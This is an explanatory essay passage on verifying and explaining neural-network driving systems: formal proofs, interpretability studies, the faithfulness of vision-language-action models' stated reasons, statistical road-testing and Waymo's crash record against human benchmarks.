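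But the car had left the lane on every lap in full fog and full low sun, so driving had already found both failures. The intermediate strengths cannot explain why it left the lane, since no lap used them. The figures of 0.69 and 0.37 instead suggest a weakness in the criterion, which counted the steering as acceptable in conditions where the car actually failed. Averaging along the road may hide a serious error at one bend. Once a car begins to drift, its camera also sees the road from positions that the verifier did not check. Ghalan and colleagues have not yet driven the network at the intermediate strengths, so they have not shown that verification found a failure that driving missed.

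Some of the results also depend heavily on *T*, because the permitted steering error is proportional to 1/*T*<sup>2</sup>. Ghalan and colleagues report that the highway verdicts hold for a range of *T* values, including the roughly 1.5 seconds that people take to react to a surprise. But at 1.5 seconds, the arterial network's fog figure of 1.01 would fall to 0.66, and the two figures of about 1.2 would fall below 0.8.

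The blended images are another weak point. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, while a blend fades everything by the same proportion. Ghalan and colleagues had first tried a physical formula for fog. Its images matched the simulator's fairly well, but they changed the steering far more than the simulator's own fog did. The blends could also look like fog but affect the steering differently.

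The study also covers only steering at 20 mph. With the same *T*, the permitted steering error at 60 mph would be nine times smaller, or less than a tenth of a degree. The networks do not control the brakes, so the study cannot show whether a car would stop for a pedestrian.

### Nobody can write down every image of a pedestrian

A specification for braking might require a braking value of at least 0.5 for every image with a pedestrian less than 20 metres ahead. The requirement on the output is easy to write, but engineers have no exact definition of which images show a person, which is also the problem with putting Fanoos's questions to a camera network. Such a definition would have to cover children, people in carnival costumes and someone half hidden behind a van.

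Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, describe correct perception as "hard if not impossible to specify". They point out that a lane is hard to define by pixel brightness, even though "the car must stay in its lane" is a clear requirement for the car's position.

Allowing small changes to the pixels of a photograph does not solve the problem. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) explains that turning the camera slightly may change every pixel. A range of pixel changes wide enough to include the new image would be too wide to give a useful bound. It would also include countless images that no camera could produce, so a counterexample might have nothing to do with driving.

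Researchers have therefore tried to describe a scene by a few physical quantities, such as the distance to the car ahead, and to work out the network's input for each set of values.

### Proofs through an image model

One approach is to train a second network to generate the images a camera would see. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for a car braking behind a stopped vehicle in the CARLA simulator. The image network takes the car's distance and speed and produces a 96-by-96-pixel grey image, which the braking network takes as input. Together, they form a single network whose two inputs are distance and speed, so the verifier no longer needs a definition of every possible image.

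The researchers asked whether the car would avoid a collision over 20 steps, or two seconds, and end up within 3.5 metres of the stopped vehicle. The car started 6 to 8 metres away at 6 to 6.4 metres per second, and its braking strength could also vary. The verifier calculated a range of possible positions and speeds after each step and used it as the starting point for the next. After 800 seconds, 55.55% of the starting conditions were still undecided. This was the best result among the eight methods they compared, and simply halving every range left 87% undecided. On average, 78% of the overestimation in the calculated ranges came from the image model and the braking network, and the rest came from the equations of motion.

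Some earlier image models also take random numbers as inputs to produce more varied scenery. The verifier then has to allow for every value of those numbers, including combinations that give unrealistic images. In the braking task, this made the final range nearly four times as wide. Verifiers can still answer such questions when they concern a single image. One set of questions in the 2026 competition concerns a network that draws a vehicle at a chosen distance, joined to another that estimates the distance from the drawing. The best tools settled 20 of the 21 questions, 12 of them with counterexamples.

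A proof of this kind holds for the drawn images, and applies to the car only if camera images would lead to the same commands. Geng and colleagues compared the two on a sample of test images and found that the braking command differed by an average of 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. This average does not rule out a large difference in a rare case, and the camera was itself simulated. Geng and colleagues also warn that their model may struggle with cluttered backgrounds and large changes in lighting, both common on city streets.

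Another approach uses geometry instead of a trained image model. Estornell and colleagues divide the image into objects and specify how each one moves when the state of the system changes. In a two-link robot arm, for example, the second link turns about its own joint and also moves with the end of the first. Their program uses these rules to calculate the highest and lowest value each pixel can take. It then layers the objects over the background and passes the resulting ranges through the controller.

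The geometric method gives a true guarantee if someone correctly describes the outline of every object in the scene and the rule for its motion. Estornell and colleagues tested the method on standard simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, where both are easy to write down. A lane with painted edges might be manageable too. But a pedestrian can bend, turn round or open an umbrella, and no short list of rotations and shifts describes all of those changes.

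### Proofs joined to statistical error bounds

Engineers can also leave the images out of the proof and treat the perception network as an instrument with a limited error. Hsieh and colleagues did this for a simulated car in which a network estimates the heading and the distance from the lane centre, and ordinary code turns those estimates into a steering angle. For each true position, they calculated how wrong the estimates could be without making the car unsafe. They then used a program-analysis tool to prove that the steering code would keep the car safe as long as the errors stayed within those margins.

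Testing is needed to check whether the errors stay within the margins. In some conditions, the network's estimates stayed within them more than 90% of the time, but for some positions and surroundings they often fell outside. The proof therefore covers the steering code, and only sampling supports the claim about the network. The method also requires a readable estimate between the camera and the steering code, which a pure end-to-end network does not provide.

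*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) attaches a probability to the error limit. Suppose an engineer records the largest perception error in each of 99 runs and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. If the next run comes from the same source as the others, there is at least a 95% chance that its largest error will be no bigger than the 95th in the list. The verifier can then calculate every path the car might take with errors up to that limit. If all of them are safe, the car has at least a 95% chance of completing the next run safely.

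A single limit on perception error for the whole run may be wider than necessary, because the errors depend on the situation. For example, a camera image may blur at high speed. Setting a separate limit for each moment does not necessarily help, because the 5% chance of failure then has to be divided among the moments. With 20 moments, each gets 0.25%, and the engineer needs at least 399 runs to set any limits. Geng and colleagues set different limits for different states of the car, which gave tighter results for a simulated car that has to climb a hill and for a one-tenth-scale racing car with a laser scanner.

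The guarantee requires known equations for the car's motion and recorded runs that are independent and come from the same conditions as future ones. Even then, a 95% guarantee allows one run in 20 to exceed the limit. The guarantee also does not carry over to new surroundings. If Pomerleau had recorded ALVINN's errors only on roads with grass at the side, the resulting limit would not have applied at the bridge.

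## How far explanations can replace a full map

If Pomerleau had known that ALVINN steered by the grass, he could have foreseen trouble at the bridge without running the network on any pictures of bridges. That short explanation would have let him predict the network's behaviour on a vast number of untried images, without a list of inputs or a pixel-by-pixel definition of a bridge.

To replace part of a map, an explanation has to predict the network's behaviour on inputs that were not used to produce it. An engineer can test this by writing down what the explanation implies for a new input, then running the network on that input and comparing the two. The grass explanation passes this test, since it implies that the network should steer badly where a guardrail replaces the grass, and the errors on Pomerleau's guardrail images were much larger. Explanations of modern driving networks have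 rarely been tested this way, and the results have been mixed.

### Heat maps of influential pixels

A heat map colours each pixel of an image according to its influence on the network's output. The simplest kind shows how much the output would change for a slight change in each pixel separately. The same calculation works for the toy braking controller, which has only two inputs. At a distance of 30 metres and a speed of 20 metres per second, only unit A is on, and braking is 0.2. Each extra metre per second adds 0.04 and each metre closer adds 0.02, so the heat map consists of these two numbers.

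Extrapolating from the heat map gives a braking value of 0.2 + 15 × 0.02 = 0.5 at 15 metres. The actual value is 0.8, because unit B, which does not appear in the heat map, becomes active at 25 metres. In a ReLU network, this kind of heat map is exact only within one linear region, and a camera network has far too many regions to make a heat map for each.

Other methods start with the output and divide it among the units of each earlier layer, in proportion to what each contributed, until they reach the pixels. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, used such a method on GTRS, a planner that scores many candidate paths on criteria such as collisions, progress and traffic-light compliance. They warn that the resulting maps can be misleading. Some of what a network detects, such as lighting or weather, has no specific location in the image. A map may also highlight everything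 except the object that matters, or reflect the car's speed rather than the image. In GTRS, the image layers tend to produce high values in the centre of the picture whatever the network is responding to. The road ahead is usually there too, so this fault could easily be mistaken for attention to the road.

Even an accurate heat map shows which pixels influence the network but not what the network detects in them. A bright patch on a cyclist might mean that the network recognises cyclists, or only that it reacts to yellow jackets, in which case it might miss a cyclist in black.

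### Concepts and circuits

To find out what a network has learned, researchers have to examine its internal units, but a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. They therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activity of one layer as a mixture of "features", only some of which can be active at a time. Motzkus and Bernhard used one with 256 features, at most 64 of them active at a time. They named features by looking at the scenes that activated them most strongly, and found several that responded to a car in front.

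To find out what a feature does, the researchers replaced its value with its average and measured how each of the planner's scores changed. The resulting diagram of which features influence which scores is called a circuit.

The features only approximate the network. The chosen version reproduced 99.5% of the variation in the layer's activity, but when GTRS drove using the reproduction, its overall driving score fell from 0.524 to 0.496. A version with 128 features reproduced 98% of the variation, and the score fell to 0.418. So the small part that the features leave out can affect the driving considerably. The features' names are also approximate, since a feature that responds most strongly to cars ahead may respond weakly to something else. Motzkus and Bernhard do not think it is generally feasible to give every feature a clear meaning.

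Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, came closer to a prediction test. Their planner, built at Purdue University, takes an image from one front camera, the car's recent motion and an instruction to go straight, left or right. It proposes 50 paths and picks one. Groups of features matched the instruction in 98.3% of scenes, but the instruction is one of the planner's inputs. When the researchers varied the inputs separately, about two-thirds of the variation in the features came from the instruction and the recent motion alone. The other third involved the image.

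In the more informative experiment, Gagvani and colleagues edited images by turning green traffic lights red, adding stop signs or adding pedestrians, and recorded which features rose or fell. They separately increased each of the most responsive features and measured how the planned braking changed. If these features explain the braking, increasing one that rises when the light turns red should make the car brake harder.

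The directions matched in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing. The correlation was 0.17, so a feature's response to the edit accounted for only about 3% of the variation in its effect on braking. The features therefore carry some information about how the planner will respond to a new scene, but not enough for an engineer to rely on. The experiment covered only planned paths, so it did not test the features in a closed loop.

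### The Motional and MIT concept display

Motional and MIT researchers took a different approach and chose the concepts first. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in September 2026) introduced the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, a module in the middle of a planner. The planner's earlier layers summarise camera and laser-scanner data, and CW-Net turns the summary into concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle". The last part of the planner then has to use those concepts to choose a path. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers trained the module on 130 million labelled scenes and also trained it to imitate the original planner's decisions.

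In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026), one of the Motional researchers, calls the explanations "causally faithful" because the concepts themselves determine what the planner does. He says the planner's driving performance differs from that of leading planners by less than 1%. This design has an advantage over attaching labels to features afterwards. If the last part of a planner took only 20 yes-or-no concepts as input, a computer could list its response to all 1,048,576 combinations.

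The concepts a driving system displays to explain its actions come from learned layers, and the display can name something that is not there. An engineer who learns that the car brakes for "approaching stopped vehicle" still has to find out which images make those layers output that concept, which is as hard as finding out which images make the car brake.

"Information leakage" can also occur in concept-based models, as another MIT News article explains. The model is supposed to base its decisions on its named concepts, but training rewards performance, so it may also use information that none of the names describe. This could happen, for example, through the exact values of the concept scores. Scores of 0.71 and 0.72 look the same to a passenger, but the later layers could use the difference as information about the scene.

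One of the tests on a private track tested a prediction. The car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed that the cone was the reason, but the display showed a stopped vehicle ahead that wasn't there. If the driver was right, the car should no longer stop at that spot once the cone was gone. The researchers removed the cone and the car still stopped, as expected if it was reacting to the vehicle shown on the display. This is good evidence about that spot, but it does not show where else the planner would detect a nonexistent vehicle.

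MIT News reports that the display's explanations significantly improved people's predictions of what the car would do in online studies that used real driving situations from Las Vegas. Testing predictions is a better measure of an explanation than asking whether people find it satisfying. However, the display can show concepts for a scene only after the planner has run on it. Someone who uses the display to predict the car's next move may not have learned what the car will do in a scene that the planner has not run on.

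### Reasons in words

Some newer driving networks, called vision-language-action models, generate a written reason before they produce a path. For example, the reason for nudging left might be that a stopped truck is blocking the right side of the lane. This text is much easier to read than a heat map, but it may have little connection to the path. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of these models, notes that in some designs the text and the path come from the same visual features, and the path does not explicitly depend on the text.

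Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four models that produce the text before the path: AutoVLA, ORION and two versions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo. They used 799 scenes from one dataset and 349 from another. They kept the images the same, rewrote the decision in the text, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and measured how far the path moved. They then subtracted the movement caused by a paraphrase and compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras. They also checked whether each model's path ended on the side given in its unedited text.

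| Model and dataset | Effect of rewriting the decision, as a share of the effect of blanking the cameras | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 8% | 187 of 202 scenes |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 10% | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 15% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 19% | 71 of 155 |

Rewriting ORION's decision had no more effect than a paraphrase, and ORION committed to a side too rarely for the second check.

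Changing the text moved Alpamayo's path more than AutoVLA's, but AutoVLA's text predicted its path well, while Alpamayo's did no better than chance. When AutoVLA's text was deleted, its path moved more than twice as far as when only the decision in the text was rewritten. AutoVLA's text therefore seems to describe a decision that the network reaches largely by other means. The description is usually right, which might satisfy a passenger, but nothing ensures that it matches the decision, so it could be wrong in unfamiliar conditions.

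Alpamayo's results may look worse than they are because Manalu and colleagues judged direction by where the path ended. A car that nudges left round a truck and then returns to the middle of the lane ends up roughly where it would have been anyway, so this method could miss the move.

Manalu and colleagues also erased the object named in a model's stated reason from the images, in 425 cases across three models. If the object was the reason for a manoeuvre, the car should do something else once the object is gone. The new reasons consistently dropped the object, but the paths did not always carry out the manoeuvre in the new text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from nudging right to nudging left while the path stayed about the same. The paper gives examples of such mismatches but does not report how often they occurred.

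Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, added hazards instead of removing objects. They used an image generator to insert fires, oncoming vehicles in the car's lane and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. Alpamayo-1.5 both gave the hazard as its reason and chose a suitable path in only 4.6% of the scenes. The best model, which the researchers had trained to keep its reasons consistent with its actions, did both in 7.6%, or five scenes. It chose a suitable path in 21 scenes, but in 16 of those it did not give the hazard as its reason. Another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged the results. Foutter and colleagues warn that none of the models had been trained on generated images, and they treat the figures as a rough indication.

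In ordinary scenes, training can make a model's stated reasons more consistent with the scene and with the path it chooses. Foutter and colleagues had Gemini check five links in each response, such as whether the reason fits the scene and whether the path fits the reason. On about 20,000 held-out scenes from Germany, all five links held in 43% of responses from a model trained only to follow the human driver's path. Adding a reward for consistency raised this to 61%, while the average distance from the human driver's path grew by about 4%. The researchers acknowledge, however, that a model could pass every check and still compute its path without using the text.

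*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) examines whether a car could compare its text with its path while driving. The comparison is difficult because the text refers to things in the scene, such as the vehicle ahead, whereas the path is a list of coordinates. A mismatch could serve as a warning, but only once the car is already in the situation.

### Using an explanation to find faults

Defenders of explanations can reply that an explanation is useful even if it does not replace the map. If it exposes one wrong cue, engineers know what to test next.

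The best evidence for this comes from another of the Motional and MIT track tests. The car reliably stopped for a cyclist, which an ordinary test would have recorded as a success. The safety driver assumed that the planner was responding to the cyclist, but the display indicated that it was not. Follow-up analysis confirmed that the planner had chosen a path that would have hit the cyclist, and that a separate emergency system had stopped the car. The safety driver became more cautious around the cyclist. The explanation revealed a fault that the driver could not have seen by watching the car, although Motional had deliberately used an experimental planner with known gaps.

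Motzkus and Bernhard found similar faults without choosing the concepts in advance. In iPad, the second planner they studied, removing the rear camera's image changed none of the features, so the planner apparently ignored that camera. In GTRS, a feature for a car close ahead influenced the traffic-light score, probably because cars often queue at lights. This suggests testing GTRS at a red light with no car in front, and behind a stopped car where there is no light, which an engineer might not otherwise have thought to do.

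The researchers also tried a repair by switching off three features that seemed to have a bad influence on several scores. The driving score rose from 0.496 to 0.593, above the original planner's 0.524. The car stayed on the road more often and caused fewer collisions, but its progress score fell from 0.64 to 0.54. This shows that the features affect driving, but it is weaker evidence that the researchers had understood them, because a change that simply makes a planner more cautious could produce much the same pattern. Switching off other sets of three features would help settle this.

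These studies support the defenders' reply on finding faults, but give much less support to the idea that an explanation can show that no faults remain. A display like CW-Net's can reveal a wrong cue only in terms of the concepts its designers chose, and in 1991 nobody would have thought to include roadside grass. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need preset concepts, but someone still has to recognise what each feature responds to, and the cue may lie in network activity that the features don't capture.

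## How much safety a given amount of driving can demonstrate

An engineer who has found one wrong cue in a driving network does not know how many others it contains, but she can still measure how often the car fails by letting it drive and counting the failures. Insurers learn how often 18-year-olds crash in much the same way, without a theory of how their brains work.

This kind of testing is relevant to the third premise of the argument from complexity, that tests sample too few situations to represent the rest. A poll's accuracy depends on how many voters the pollster asks and how she chooses them, and hardly at all on whether there are one million voters or 100 million. Similarly, the number of miles a test needs does not depend on the number of possible camera images, so a million miles can be informative even though it is a negligible share of all possible driving. However, the test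 gives only a failure rate and does not show where the remaining failures are.

### The rule of three

Suppose a car fails on average *r* times per mile. The chance that it drives *n* miles without failing is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which for small *r* is very close to e<sup>−*rn*</sup>. This chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. So if a car has driven *n* miles without a failure, either its failure rate is below 3/*n* or its failure-free run had a less than 5% chance of happening. Statisticians call 3/*n* a 95% upper limit on the rate.

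According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), human driving in the United States has involved around 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, without improving. To show that a car has at most one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a developer would need 300 million miles without a fatal crash. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, made this calculation famous in 2016. With a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they got 275 million miles, which would take 100 test cars about twelve and a half years of driving day and night at 25 mph.

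A single fatal crash during the test raises the requirement considerably:

| Fatal crashes during the test | Miles needed to show at most one per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 million |
| 1 | 474 million |
| 2 | 630 million |
| 5 | 1.05 billion |

A car that is safer than required can easily fail the test. If its true rate of fatal crashes is half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of driving 300 million miles without a fatal crash. Even at a tenth of the permitted rate, the chance is 74%.

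Measuring the rate accurately takes far more driving than putting a limit on it. The random variation in a count is about the square root of the count, so an estimate within 20% of the true rate requires about 96 fatal crashes. At 1.09 per 100 million miles, that takes 8.8 billion miles, the same figure Kalra and Paddock give.

### Why aerospace engineers gave up on testing

Researchers had made the same argument about aircraft software more than 20 years earlier. In 1993, Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods could not establish the reliability such software needs, because the tests would take far too long. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*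 (2011), they recalled that a requirement of less than one failure in a billion hours had prompted their paper. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take three billion hours of failure-free running, or about 340 years on a thousand computers.

Software can have a failure rate even though a fixed program always does the same thing with the same input. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, another paper by the same two NASA researchers, explains that the inputs arrive at random. ALVINN would have steered the same way every time it received a particular image of a bridge, so how often it failed depended on how often the road led to a bridge.

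Butler and Finelli also rejected two ways of shortening the tests. The first was to extrapolate from the growing gaps between failures as engineers repair a program. The second was to run separately written programs side by side. If a planner makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 hours and a checking program misses one mistake in 10,000, an undetected mistake would occur once in 100 million hours, but only if the programs fail independently. A scene that causes one to fail may well cause the other to fail too, and confirming independence by experiment would take as much testing as the engineers were trying to avoid. The same difficulty applies to a driving network and a learned layer that checks it, especially if the two share sensors or training data.

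Driving has a much looser target than aviation. One fatal crash per 100 million miles is one per 3.3 million hours at an average of 30 mph, about 300 times the rate Littlewood and Strigini considered. A robotaxi company can also have thousands of cars on the road. Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week, according to a company statement in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). At that pace, 300 million miles take about 75 weeks.

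A large fleet can now complete an amount of testing that was out of reach for a hundred cars. However, it collects most of those miles with passengers on board and pedestrians nearby, so somebody has to decide to allow the cars onto public roads before the evidence of their safety exists.

### Starting with more than nothing

Unlike the rule of three, Bayesian statistics takes into account what engineers knew about the car before the test. It starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates based on earlier evidence, and adjusts those probabilities as the car drives.

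For one convenient type of prior, in which the probability falls exponentially as the failure rate rises, the earlier evidence is equivalent to a number of failure-free miles. Suppose proofs, track tests and inspections have made an engineer 95% sure that the car has less than one fatal crash per 50 million miles. Her prior is then equivalent to 150 million miles without a fatal crash, the distance needed to support the same limit by driving alone. After another 150 million such miles, she can be 95% sure that the rate is below one per 100 million miles.

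Stronger initial opinions further reduce the amount of driving needed. Suppose a second engineer is 90% sure that the fatal crash rate is one per billion miles, and thinks that if he is wrong, it is one per 10 million. After 24 million miles without a fatal crash, the probability he assigns to the higher rate drops from 10% to 1%.

He needs so few miles to get this result because he has ruled out every rate in between. If he had also allowed a 10% chance that the rate is one per 50 million miles, and lowered his confidence in the good rate to 80%, the chance of that middle rate would still be 7% after the same 24 million miles. A car with that rate has a 62% chance of driving 24 million miles without a fatal crash, so the test does little to rule it out.

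*Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues) reports that participants in a 2024 seminar proposed using a strong safety case as the prior. The developer would monitor the cars in service and update the probability that each claim in the safety case is true. Minor failures would then also count as evidence. For example, if the safety case assumes that the cameras lose sight of a pedestrian no more than once in a given number of miles, engineers can check that claim before anyone is hurt. The participants also noted that the monitored quantities may be correlated, and that there is no settled way to combine confidence in many small claims into confidence in the whole safety case.

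For a learned controller, the prior has to come from the kinds of proof and explanation engineers currently have. A proof about steering at 20 mph in simulated fog cannot replace many million miles of driving in city traffic. A regulator who distrusts the developer's prior can reasonably give it little weight, which moves the required test distance back towards 300 million miles.

### The operational profile

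A test result applies to future driving only if the test miles resemble the future miles. The operational profile is the frequency of each kind of situation in actual use. Suppose a car has one serious failure per 100 million miles on dry roads and one per million in snow. Tests in Phoenix would measure the dry-road rate accurately. In a city where 5% of the miles are in snow, the car would fail about once in 17 million miles, six times as often as the tests suggested.

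Differences in profile can be harder to spot than snow. In IEEE Spectrum's *Why AI Makes It Hard to Prove That Self-Driving Cars Are Safe*, Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, imagined a car trained in summer, when nobody wore a hat, that later encountered someone wearing one. He also suggested that after 10 billion trouble-free simulated miles, a company could argue that anything missing from the simulator must be rare. That argument requires evidence from real roads of how often such things occur, because the simulator cannot provide it.

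### Changing software and shared faults

The rule of three assumes the car stays the same throughout the test, but developers update their software frequently. Suppose a release stays in service for four weeks and drives 16 million miles. At the human rates that Waymo uses for comparison, average drivers would have about 60 crashes with injuries over that distance, so the developer could soon tell whether the release was much better or worse. They would have about three crashes with a serious or fatal injury, so even if the release had no such crashes, that would be modest evidence. At a rate of one fatal crash per 100 million miles, they would most likely have no fatal crashes.

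Waymo therefore combines the miles from all its releases and relies on separate checks to decide whether each new release is safe. It notes that researchers have long grouped several manufacturers' systems together to study technologies such as automatic braking. The combined figure is good evidence about the company's record, but it applies to a future release only if the checks would catch one that was worse than those before it.

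Troubitsyna and colleagues describe a related problem with how some companies build up mileage. A company drives a certain distance with a safety driver, takes the absence of crashes as evidence of safety, and then adds more miles without a safety driver. If there is a crash, the company may argue that the situation was extremely rare, that the other driver was at fault, or that the next version of the software has fixed the problem. Each of these may be true, but a developer who can discard failures after seeing them can produce a good record from almost any car, so the developer has to define what counts as a failure in advance.

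The failures also have to be independent. All the cars in a fleet may run the same software, so a situation that causes one to fail may cause the next to fail too. In December 2023 a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards at an angle, because the software had mispredicted how the pickup would move. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. If failures tended to come in groups of ten, there would be only a tenth as many groups as failures, and a developer would need about ten times as many failure-free miles to rule out a given failure rate.

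### A thousand rare flaws

Testing is much better at measuring some failure rates than at reducing them. Suppose a car has 1,000 separate flaws, and meets the situation that triggers each one once in 10 million miles on average. Together they cause one failure per 10,000 miles. A second car has the same failure rate, but all its failures come from a single flaw. The developer drives each car for a million miles and repairs every flaw that appears:

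| | 1,000 rare flaws | One common flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in a million miles | about 100 | about 100 |
| Different flaws found | about 95 | 1 |
| Failure rate after repairs | one per 11,000 miles | none |

The test measures both cars' failure rates equally well. But a million miles of driving has only a 9.5% chance (1 − e<sup>−0.1</sup>) of revealing any particular rare flaw, so about 905 of the first car's thousand flaws remain, and its failure rate is still about 90% of what it was. Finding 95% of the flaws would take 30 million miles, and the remaining 50 would still cause one failure per 200,000 miles.

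The developer may also overestimate her progress. If she runs the repaired car through recordings of the same million miles, it will complete them without a failure. She might then use the rule of three to conclude that its failure rate is below one per 333,000 miles, even though it would fail about 90 times in a new million miles.

Nobody knows how many rare flaws a real driving network has, but the example shows why a long list of repaired faults is weak evidence that few remain. Failures on new roads are better evidence. If most are of kinds the developer has already seen, few flaws probably remain, but if nearly all are of new kinds, the developer has probably found only a small share of the flaws.

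### Waymo's record

Waymo has by far the most published evidence. Up to June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports how many fewer crashes they had, regardless of fault, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts in this table are calculated from those figures. The ranges allow for chance variation in Waymo's count and treat the human rate as exact.

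| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag inflated in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The reduction varies greatly with the type of crash. At junctions, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, against an expected 404. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, against an expected 169, and rear-end crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Injury crashes with pedestrians fell by 93%, and those with cyclists by 86%.

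The method comes from papers by Waymo's own researchers. The most recent, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), is a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles. It too found the largest reduction in crashes between vehicles at junctions. An earlier study by Waymo's researchers, covering 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer injury crashes, so the reduction has stayed about the same while the fleet has grown, the software has changed and the service has spread to new cities. This is some evidence that results from earlier miles still apply to later versions of the software.

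### How to build a human benchmark

These percentages depend as much on the human figures as on Waymo's. Companies have to report even minor crashes of driverless cars to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, whereas human drivers often don't tell the police. Waymo took its human rates from police records in the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out motorways. It raised the injury rate to allow for an estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without this adjustment, the human rate would fall from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.6, and Waymo's reduction would shrink from 82% to 74%.

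Confusing units can easily have a larger effect. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* gives the US rate as about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. But a fleet's record counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, and most crashes involve more than one vehicle. The comparable human figure is therefore the number of crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo puts this at 3.3 for the whole country in 2022, compared with 1.9 crashes per million miles.

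Waymo also weights the human crash rate by location, since its cars often drive on busy city streets where people crash more. It could not adjust for the time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers are yearly averages. If Waymo cannot get a police report in time, it marks the crash as "unknown" in the most serious category. If two such crashes proved serious, the count would rise from three to five and the reduction would fall from 95% to 91%, which is still large.

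### Checks by other researchers

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, published its own comparison as a preprint, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It covered about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger dealt with the reporting problem differently, by reading the companies' descriptions of 977 incidents and judging whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors. They discarded incidents such as scraping the underside of the car on the way into a car park.

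For Waymo's driverless cars, 64 crashes remained, or 1.28 per million miles. The human rate in the same areas was 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% range of 60% to 75%. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers, though that figure is based on only two crashes.

Other results were less certain because they were based on few crashes. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but this was based on about two crashes. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, with a range from 0.38 to 3.69, so the true rate could be much lower or much higher than the human rate. Waymo's later figures, which cover five times as many miles and use a different definition of a crash, show a clear reduction in crashes with cyclists.

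Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective, but the decisions can be checked against the study's own data. The companies' reports mentioned police involvement in 16% of the crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged not reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 68% of the reportable ones. Across all companies, these percentages come to about 180 crashes with police involvement, more than the 159 that Teoh and colleagues counted as possibly reportable, although they take the percentages as a sign that their method overstated the number of crashes the police heard about. If the count for Waymo were low by the same proportion, its rate would be about 64% below the human rate instead of 68%.

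The human benchmark matters more. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate in San Francisco at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. The adjustment for unreported crashes explains only a small part of this gap. Most of the rest presumably comes from geography, since Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area and Waymo weighted its figure towards the streets its cars use. Waymo's injury rate also differs between the two studies, because Waymo counts any alleged injury and Teoh and colleagues discarded many minor incidents. The overall reductions in injury crashes are nearly identical, at 81% and 82%. That agreement is reassuring, but the fivefold difference between the human benchmarks for the same city shows that the 95% ranges leave out an important source of uncertainty.

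Another objection is that many driverless cars are empty, which makes their crashes look less severe because there is nobody inside to injure. In Jang (2026), *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, an analysis of driverless crashes from several companies, 28% of the more serious crashes injured someone, compared with 66% for human drivers. Among occupied driverless cars, the figure was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the difference between driverless cars and human drivers. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer to the claim that empty cars explain most of the reduction in injury crashes, though they probably explain some of it.

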